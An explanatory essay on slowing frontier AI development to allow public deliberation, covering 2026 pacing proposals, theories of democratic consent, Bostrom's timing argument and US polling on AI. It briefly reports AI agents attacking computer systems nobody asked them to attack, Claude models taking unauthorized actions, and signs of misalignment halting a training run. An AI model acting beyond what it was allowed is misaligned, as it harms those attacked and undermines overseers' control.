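# Slowing AI Development to Gain Public Understanding, Democratic Deliberation and Legitimacy

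## What would a slowdown give the public time to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, whether by the companies themselves, a law or a treaty. A pause is a slowdown that stops a defined activity, such as training larger models, for a time or until a condition is met.

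People who want a slowdown usually want it for safety, so that researchers have longer to find out whether they can control the systems they build. There is also a democratic argument. Frontier AI may change work, security and politics for billions of people who have had no part in deciding how, or how fast, companies build it. If development were slower, citizens might learn what is at stake and make up their minds, and legislatures might then permit, limit or forbid what comes next. This argument doesn't depend on the public choosing restrictions, since people could well decide after two years of thought that companies should carry on.

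### The calls to slow down in 2026

Proposals made in 2026, many of them from inside the industry, turned this into a practical matter. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a whole country of geniuses inside a data center. At the time, he called for firmer and earlier regulation. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power, following the example of aviation safety, and the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

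A month later, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signers. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for it.

By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI development itself to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His plan had three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed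 to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing does not mean halting training.

Dario Amodei's rivals backed his call for a slowdown within the day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right," Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear whether they all meant the same thing by "slow." David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support for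 a slowdown was either a bid for regulatory capture (companies bending regulation to their own advantage) or an election-season stunt.

Eleven weeks later Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long opening stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend, and to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the decision, according to a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100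 staff to safety work. This was a pause in the plain sense of the word, though a narrow one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still described stopping or pausing AI development as a whole as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who slows down, and who can back out

A company's own choice, a legal limit and an international agreement can all produce the same delay of six weeks or six months. They differ in who decides and in how easily someone can undo the decision.

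A company can delay its own work at short notice. Several did in 2026, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither of those two stopped development. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was keeping its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied signs of misalignment. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behavior its makers want.) Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training around the same time, after Claude models took unauthorized actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

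A company that slows down voluntarily can also decide on its own to stop doing so. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported the company's explanation that a developer who pauses while others push ahead lets those with the weakest protections set the pace. That worry is reasonable, and it is also a reason not to rely much on a voluntary pledge. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company has really delayed its work. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one batch of models and would have spent the winter refining them anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the companies' temporary changes were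 a good first step, but that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

A legal limit would bind every company in a country, including the reluctant ones. The testing that Amodei proposed in June applied to the release of models, so a company could in principle keep training bigger ones without releasing them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that by November he favored blocking even the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and force a pause by law, and other members of Congress have their own bills. However, a national law would not bind companies in other countries.

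On Amodei's figures, a slowdown confined to democracies would give the public at most about an extra year before a given capability arrives, and perhaps half that. He argued in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. In November he put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a laboratory with a 12-month lead drops to half speed while its rivals keep theirs, the rivals catch up after 24 months, by which time the laboratory has given up 12 months of progress. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, since they would then slow down too.

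Only an international agreement could lift that ceiling. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang think one is more feasible than it sounds. They liken the race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only when he stops trusting the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Players in a stag hunt who can verify that the others are cooperating have good reason to cooperate too, so assurance can replace force. But Washington or Beijing may prefer winning the race to having everyone slow down. In that case the race isn't a stag hunt, and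 assurance won't be enough.

### Time for researchers and time for citizens

The early debate about slowing AI was mostly about safety. In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people who worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. She pointed out that societies had held back other technologies and that a race was not inevitable. Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to develop shared safety rules, though they also objected to leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders. The laboratories did not stop. Later in 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that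 a pause would backfire, partly because alignment researchers need powerful models to test their ideas on.

Similarly, Amodei now says that a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate.

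His objection to an early pause applies to laboratory work but only partly to the public, since people can discuss who should control a powerful machine before it exists. Still, his June essay gives some reason to think that they would have made little use of the opportunity. He recalls that most policymakers in those years saw AI as something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that it was hard to convince them it needed anything other than a hands-off policy.

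Public deliberation also requires that people know about the delay, whereas researchers can make good use of one that is kept secret within a company. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay on November 30, after it had begun, and it runs through the weeks between the midterm elections and the seating of a new Congress. Six weeks may be enough to harden a computer system, but a legislature, or anyone planning a public debate, could probably have done little in that time.

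### Four steps from attention to a binding decision

For extra time to end in a public decision, four things have to happen:

1. People pay attention to frontier AI and learn something about it.
2. Their opinions become considered.
3. Institutions turn those opinions into a decision.
4. The decision binds the developers.

A slowdown would allow time for each of these but wouldn't guarantee any of them. Attention, for example, seems to have grown more because of events than because time passed. Amodei attributes policymakers' new openness to months of mounting evidence of AI's power, above all the serious risk to computer security that his company's Claude Mythos Preview model revealed. Berkowitz reported that by September people were panicking about doom scenarios and legislators had noticed they could win points by cracking down. If new capabilities are what draw people's attention, slowing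 their arrival could also slow public learning.

Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A slowdown would help most after the effects have begun to show but before too much depends on the technology. If it came earlier, the public might not be paying attention.

People can pay attention to an issue without forming a considered opinion, which is a view held after meeting the relevant facts and the opposing arguments. Suppose a woman hears that the town wants to close her street to cars, and she is against it. Then she reads the traffic counts and talks to a neighbor whose child was nearly run over and a shopkeeper who needs deliveries. Her opinion is now a considered one, even if she is still against the closure. A year of headlines about AI could go by without most people having any such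 conversation, or with most hearing only from the side that buys more advertising.

Even if public opinion does mature, someone still has to decide. Authorization is a decision to permit, limit or forbid a course of AI development, made through a procedure that has the authority to make it. A planning office, for example, can grant a building permit, grant it with a height limit, or refuse it, and the builder cannot substitute a petition showing that the neighbors like the drawings. Similarly, a poll in favor of slower AI authorizes nothing until a legislature or another body with the authority to decide acts on it.

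What the public could do with a slowdown depends heavily on its length. In June, Amodei worried that even the early policy responses were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic's six weeks are about a ninth of a year, and the six months that the signers of the 2023 letter wanted would have been half a year. Even if a legislature had a full year, it could use the time to work on other issues.

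A solemn public decision can also be non-binding. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence", covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The president's signature does not make the accord law, and a company that later found the terms inconvenient could do what Anthropic did with its own commitment in February.

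Even a binding decision may lack legitimacy, which is its rightfulness for the people it binds. Football players who think the referee got a penalty wrong will usually still accept that the call was the referee's to make, but they would not accept it from a spectator, even one with a better view. Their belief that a call is rightful is perceived legitimacy. A decision can have this without being legitimate, since players may still trust a referee who has taken a bribe. With AI, people disagree even about who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving the decision to Amodei, while the signers of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence wanted nobody to build, without strong public support, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task.

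## Does AI development need the public's consent?

The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in." Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signers, along with Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, puts the total at more than 133,000. Unions and religious groups, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, have since endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which has the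 same two conditions.

Public consent is a separate question from safety. Even if every AI scientist vouched for a system's safety, the public could still turn it down.

### The argument in five steps

The case for waiting until the public agrees goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would have grave effects on everyone, and people could not easily reverse them.
2. A decision with effects of that kind needs authorization from the people it affects.
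3. A few companies are now making the decision without it.
4. Authorization takes time, because people have to learn about the issue and institutions have to act.
5. So development should wait, or at least slow down, until the people it affects have authorized it.

Dario Amodei has conceded much of this himself. When Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025), and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes him speculating that a competent security official might call the "country of geniuses" he foresees the most serious national security threat in a century.

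The argument depends most on the claim that a decision to build superintelligence needs the public's authorization. Someone could believe that superintelligence will transform every life on Earth, that a handful of executives are deciding whether to build it, and that legislatures are slow, and still see no reason to stop as long as the executives are careful and the results are good.

Irreversibility matters because it rules out asking people afterward. Superintelligence may not allow a trial run like Stockholm's congestion charge. In 2006 the city charged drivers to enter the center for seven months, switched the system off, and then held a referendum on whether to bring it back. Residents who disliked the charge had lost very little by trying it.

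The argument is about superintelligence, though, and companies are now training only their next models. A model that is somewhat better at writing code and reading X-rays wouldn't ordinarily need a public vote. But nobody knows in advance which training run will take AI past the point where people can still change course. If the public waits to decide until a model is plainly superintelligent, it may be too late to refuse. Requiring public approval for every earlier model would mean years of decisions about products such as coding assistants. Slowing all AI development is a compromise between the two, but it also delays many steps that would have done no harm.

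### Why the people affected should decide

Democratic theorists have defended the need for authorization in several ways. The simplest is the all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed in 1970. Under this principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same idea to AI, on the grounds that AI already influences who gets a loan or a university place.

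The all-affected principle needs some limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that when four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote, because she has a right to decide whom she marries. Companies have rights too, including the right to develop products without asking everyone first. But those rights usually don't include putting other people in serious danger, which is why the owner of an apartment can't store dynamite in it. So the principle is most convincing where AI might kill people or leave them unable to govern themselves, and weaker where AI would put them out of business, which competitors have long been free to do.

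Philip Pettit is concerned with power more than with harm. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that you are unfree if anyone can interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never do. A tenant is unfree if her landlord can evict her at any time for any reason, even if he never would. A company in sole control of superintelligence would dominate everyone else in the same way, however kind its intentions. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks that a state avoids dominating its citizens only when they have equally shared control over those in power. Slowing AI development therefore helps only if people use the time to gain some control over it. A laboratory that took ten years to build superintelligence instead of two, and still answered to nobody, would dominate people just as much.

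John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas both tied legitimacy to public justification. Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons they can all follow. Habermas wanted laws to be traceable to real discussion among free and equal citizens. Amodei's long essays might do fairly well on Rawls's test. Curing disease and staying ahead of dictatorships are reasons most citizens could accept, or at least argue with, unlike pleasing investors. The essays would still fail Habermas's test, because readers had no part in the decision the essays explain.

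Both philosophers were writing mainly about laws and constitutions, and a company that trains a model isn't passing a law. An executive could say that he sells a product that nobody has to buy. That answer is good enough for a spreadsheet program, but it is much less convincing for a product that might change people's lives as deeply as any law would, even if they never buy it.

Other theorists also judge legitimacy by results. Fritz Scharpf, who studied the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems well. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how open, accountable and inclusive the decision-making process is. A central bank has little input legitimacy, since citizens don't vote on interest rates, but people tolerate it if it keeps inflation down and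 publishes its reasoning.

AI companies could similarly argue that if their models cure cancer, few patients will ask who authorized the training run. But output legitimacy depends on results, which aren't available when someone is deciding whether to take an irreversible risk. Unlike AI companies, the central bank was also set up by a legislature that can change its mandate. Expertise doesn't give the companies legitimacy either. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best are therefore entitled to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbor should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

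### Consultation and control

AI companies sometimes ask the public what it wants. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once had about 1,000 Americans help update the constitution, the written principles that guide Claude's behavior. Lovely calls such exercises little more than market research, because the company decides whether and how to use the answers.

In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, had already made the distinction behind this complaint. They argue that democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control, since whoever accepts the inputs still sets the agenda and decides where they are welcome. Lazar and Pascal expected investors to win when their returns conflicted with the public interest, for example over what data to train on. They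 also thought the debate about guardrails had skipped the earlier question of whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, which they define as a system that can do any kind of cognitive work at least as well as the median human. The public might well choose to build it, in which case Lazar and Pascal would want a strong public developer alongside the private ones.

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation helps show how far the companies have gone in involving the public. Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI developers usually only inform or consult people. The Americans who worked on Claude's constitution arguably did a little more than that, but nobody offered them the option of not having Claude at all.

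Lazar and Pascal give another reason for deciding early. Even an AGI that did exactly what people asked would probably govern better than people do, so Lazar and Pascal expect institutions to hand it one task after another until it sets society's priorities as well as carrying them out. This is a guess about how people would behave. If it's right, though, a public that allowed AGI without much thought could lose the ability to reverse that decision.

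### What would count as buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence long and does not define "strong public buy-in." Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, seems to have had something like a poll in mind. In Hardin's announcement, he complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added that his institute had. The institute had surveyed only Americans, 64 percent of whom wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The survey showed that many Americans object, but a survey can't authorize either a refusal or a launch.

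Elected governments can go against the polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls in which majorities of 55 to 77 percent thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. It could fairly reply that voters chose it and that surveys don't bind a president. But people who voted in 2024 were choosing between packages of positions on prices, immigration and much else, and few of them can have thought they were deciding how fast AI should develop.

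A referendum would let voters decide this question separately from other issues, but they could only answer yes or no. Legislators can write conditions into a law and amend them later. A treaty could bind several countries at once, but voters have little influence over the negotiators, and some of the governments signing it would have come to power without free elections. Legislators who have never considered superintelligence haven't decided to allow it, though companies might point out that the law already permits what they do and that people in a free country generally don't need permission for what no law forbids.

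A law passed after open debate, with refusal as a real option, seems the least that could reasonably count as public consent. Polls could then show whether the public supports it. "Strong" support presumably means more than 51 percent, which would let a large minority block superintelligence indefinitely. Many countries also let a minority block constitutional amendments, because mistakes there are hard to undo. But the prohibition on superintelligence would need public authorization too, since it would restrict patients hoping for new treatments as well as companies.

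### Earlier technologies and unanimous consent

Societies have adopted most technologies, including the car, the internet and the smartphone, without a vote. If inventors had needed permission from everyone they might affect, some of these technologies would still be unavailable. Governments eventually regulated cars, with rules on everything from driving tests to seat belts, but only after many people had bought them.

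Someone who thinks superintelligence needs public authorization can accept all of this, because the argument for authorization covers only grave effects that people can't easily reverse. Lazar and Pascal also point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. The strength of the argument depends largely on whether superintelligence would resemble the car or be unlike any earlier technology. If it develops more slowly and has milder effects than its builders expect, lawmakers could regulate it as they went along, and the argument for seeking authorization first would be much weaker.

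Another objection is that people will never all agree. Some critics of AI companies do write as if each person had to consent. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, condemns the companies for deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people, and Lovely describes Amodei as having made a nonconsensual choice to gamble with everyone's lives. If every person's consent were literally required, nobody could build anything or impose a pause, because at least one of eight billion people would object.

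Democracies avoid the problem by seeking agreement on a procedure. People who lose a vote must still obey the result if they had an equal say and keep their basic rights. It is less clear whether a majority may accept a risk of death on behalf of everyone else. Governments routinely do so when the risk is small, for example when they raise a speed limit. A one-in-ten chance of killing everybody would be very different, which is one reason to want more than a bare majority.

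### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to publicize the dangers of superintelligence, now worries about the harm of postponing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and aging that a superintelligence might cure. He supposes that if it did, people would die only at the rate healthy 20-year-olds do today and would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 years without it.

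Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result is sensitive to how much AI medicine could do. If it added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent.

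A slowdown is much less drastic than never launching, so Bostrom also compares launch dates, assuming that safety research gradually lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs people's chance of dying in the meantime. With the figures above and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, a year's delay would have to cut that risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. His best delay is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In many of his scenarios, the delay should also come late, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Developers would build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers could learn most when they had the actual system to study.

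These calculations give no weight to legitimacy. Time the public spends making up its mind counts as a loss unless it also makes AI safer. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and he warns in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other factors would matter in deciding which timeline is best overall. The simple formula also uses only averages. It rates a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years as slightly better than leaving everyone alone, though hardly any of the 97 percent would agree to it.

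Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The comparison is good, but surgeons need the patient's consent. The patient may refuse even when the odds plainly favor surgery, and a surgeon who operated anyway couldn't defend herself by citing survival statistics. Humanity is also many patients who want different things. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier AI launch than people who are comfortable and secure. His paper is therefore a poor reason to proceed without asking voters, though it is a strong argument to present to them.

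He is right, however, that waiting isn't neutral, since a dying woman whom AI medicine would have saved hasn't consented to the delay. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, and a six-week delay put that off by six weeks, about seven million people would die in the meantime. Both assumptions are very uncertain. The organizers of the Statement on Superintelligence would add that work on controllable AI tools for specific health problems could continue during the delay. Still, the possible deaths are a good reason to set a deadline for public deliberation.

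Bostrom's late pause might have one advantage for voters, who could judge a real system instead of a forecast. But a company would already have the system by then, leaving the public in the position of Pettit's tenant.

### National decisions for a global public

In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, the all-affected principle implies that nearly everyone in the world should, in principle, have a say in nearly everything. That sounds absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less so for superintelligence. An act of Congress gives no vote to the roughly 96 percent of the world's people who are not American.

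Landemore and Tang want to fill this gap with a global citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments. Whether such a group could authorize anything is a separate question. Until something like it exists, only national decisions are binding, and a country has a better claim to forbid superintelligence on its own than to allow it. If Congress forbade it, a farmer in Kenya would miss out on possible benefits, perhaps large ones, but if Congress allowed it and it went badly wrong, he could lose everything. Even a ban would do little for him, though, if another country went ahead.

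### A slowdown that nobody voted for

If a few executives have no right to decide for everyone that AI development should go fast, it isn't obvious that they have a right to decide that it should slow down. Karpf's criticism of Amodei in September was mainly about self-interest. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic. Supervisors can do their work inside banks because the government requires them to be there and can fine the banks heavily. He expects evaluators without that government backing to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

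The best reply is that nobody needs permission to hold back. A property developer who plans a tower may leave the lot empty for another year without consulting the neighbors, even those who would have objected to the tower. A company that trains its next model six weeks late leaves most of the public's options open. Amodei also called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies, so he wasn't asking for the industry to make the final decision.

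This works well for one company acting alone but badly for a pact among competitors, who would be limiting what everyone else can buy, including medicine, and who might benefit from the lack of competition. Such a pact would be closer to a private law and would need public approval. Even a single company that delays still decides for everyone what counts as safe enough.

Amodei told CBS in September that he was open to some kind of joint governance by democratically elected governments, but that it would be "the work of years." Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the technology could arrive well before those governments are ready to refuse it.

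## How has public opinion on AI changed since 2018?

Americans are warier of AI than they were in 2018, although much of the change came within a single year and some groups have moved in opposite directions. The many polls on the subject are hard to compare because pollsters keep asking different questions. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and still knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes. They also warned that simply changing the terminology can produce very different answers. Trends are therefore most reliable when one pollster has asked the same kind of sample the same question more than once.

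### Mild support before ChatGPT

In June 2018, YouGov gave 2,000 American adults a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, such as translation and diagnosing disease, then asked how much they supported or opposed developing it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), who designed the survey at Oxford, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that 41 percent were in favor, 22 percent were against, 28 percent took neither side and 10 percent didn't know. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation, funded the survey. Examples like translation may have made people a little more favorable.

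People were already much less sure about advanced AI. When Zhang and Dafoe described machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, support dropped to 31 percent, with 27 percent opposed. About a third expected such machines to be bad for humanity and about a quarter expected them to be good.

The sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones asked Americans a similar question every week from 2020 to 2022, with answers from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports an average of 4.48 in April 2022, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 4. In 82 weeks, the average never fell below 4.

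### The jump in 2023

The clearest long-running series of surveys comes from Pew Research Center (2026), whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The latest survey had 3,488 adult respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
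|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came in less than eight months, between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Pew had reworded its question after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were. But these two surveys used the same wording, so rewording doesn't explain the 14-point jump between them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the December survey. By August, millions of people had tried it, and well-known scientists had warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. British opinion moved in the same direction, though less sharply. Dreksler and colleagues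 cite a survey in which the share of Britons who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose by five points between July 2022 and August 2023.

Since then, Pew's overall figure for concern about AI has hardly changed, even though AI has become far more capable. But concern has shifted considerably within some age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

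### A thaw, then a chill

In April 2024 Jones began a daily survey that asks people how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." He codes the seven answers from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had responded. Average support fell from 0.99, or about "somewhat agree", in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 days.

Between those two averages, support rose and then fell by a larger amount. Jones fitted two straight lines to the data, which show support rising by about 0.41 points a year until around April 18, 2025 (standard error 19 days), then falling by about 0.98 points a year. These rates imply a peak of about 1.4 or 1.5, so the decline since the peak is considerably larger than the difference between the first month and the last. Jones calls both this analysis and his forecast that support would reach almost exactly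 zero in December 2026 speculative.

Jones pays for the survey himself and can afford only 11 respondents a day, so a single day's result means very little. Even his 30-day averages rest on only about 330 people. He gives them margins of error of about 0.05, but closer to 0.2 seems more realistic for samples of that size. Even with the wider margin, the fall is too large to attribute to chance.

His respondents are also probably more comfortable with technology than most Americans, since they come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 412 of them, fewer than one in 20, were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Jones found slightly more support among older people, while in Pew's survey the over-65s were the most concerned group. Retired people who answer surveys on Prolific may not be typical of retired people in general. His series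 is therefore more reliable for the direction in which opinion has moved than for its level.

Jones's two series should not be joined, because their questions differ. Respondents to the weekly survey said whether they opposed or supported AI, while respondents to the daily one agree or disagree with a favorable statement, and people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Joining the series would make support appear to double, from 0.48 above neutral in April 2022 (a weekly average of 4.48) to 0.99 above neutral when the daily survey started two years later. Pew recorded its jump in concern during the same period.

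Gallup's surveys with Bentley University also show opinion warming and then cooling. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in May 2026, when 3,270 adults took part. The share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI grew from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026. The public has not become more comfortable with AI as more people feel informed about it, though self-rated knowledge is weak evidence that people have learned much.

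The improvement in public opinion of AI before 2025 is less certain than the rest of the trend. Pew's measure of concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, found that worry had risen since 2023 and was almost unchanged since the previous summer. These organizations measured different things, and someone who feels uneasy about AI in daily life can still conclude that it does as much good as harm.

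There is better evidence that Americans have become more negative about AI. Besides Gallup and Jones, Quinnipiac University asked in both April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44 to 55 percent, while 34 percent of the 1,397 adults in the second poll expected more good (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Young people account for a good part of the change. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026, and Jones also found a steeper decline among younger respondents. Pew's figures for the same age group also show young Americans turning against AI. With three separate series in agreement, this is probably the best-supported trend of the last two years.

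The gap between Quinnipiac's 55 percent and Gallup's 39 percent comes mainly from the answers each poll offered, since opinion didn't improve by 16 points in the less than two months between them. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm, while Gallup also let them answer that AI did equal amounts of each, which 52 percent did. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that all used random samples and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

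Poll results depend as much on what the question is about as on the answers offered. In early 2025, 56 percent of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI's impact only a little or not at all. In September 2026, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of that difference may reflect a change in opinion, since a lot had happened in the meantime. But Rethink Priorities asked how much people actually worry, while Quinnipiac suggested a frightening possibility and asked whether it concerned them.

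### Republicans and Democrats change places

Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI, even after controlling for age, income and education. Democrats are now the more worried party. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) report Pew data showing that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI grew from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent. Roser puts the 2026 figures at 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. Pew's total has stayed stable since 2023 largely because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

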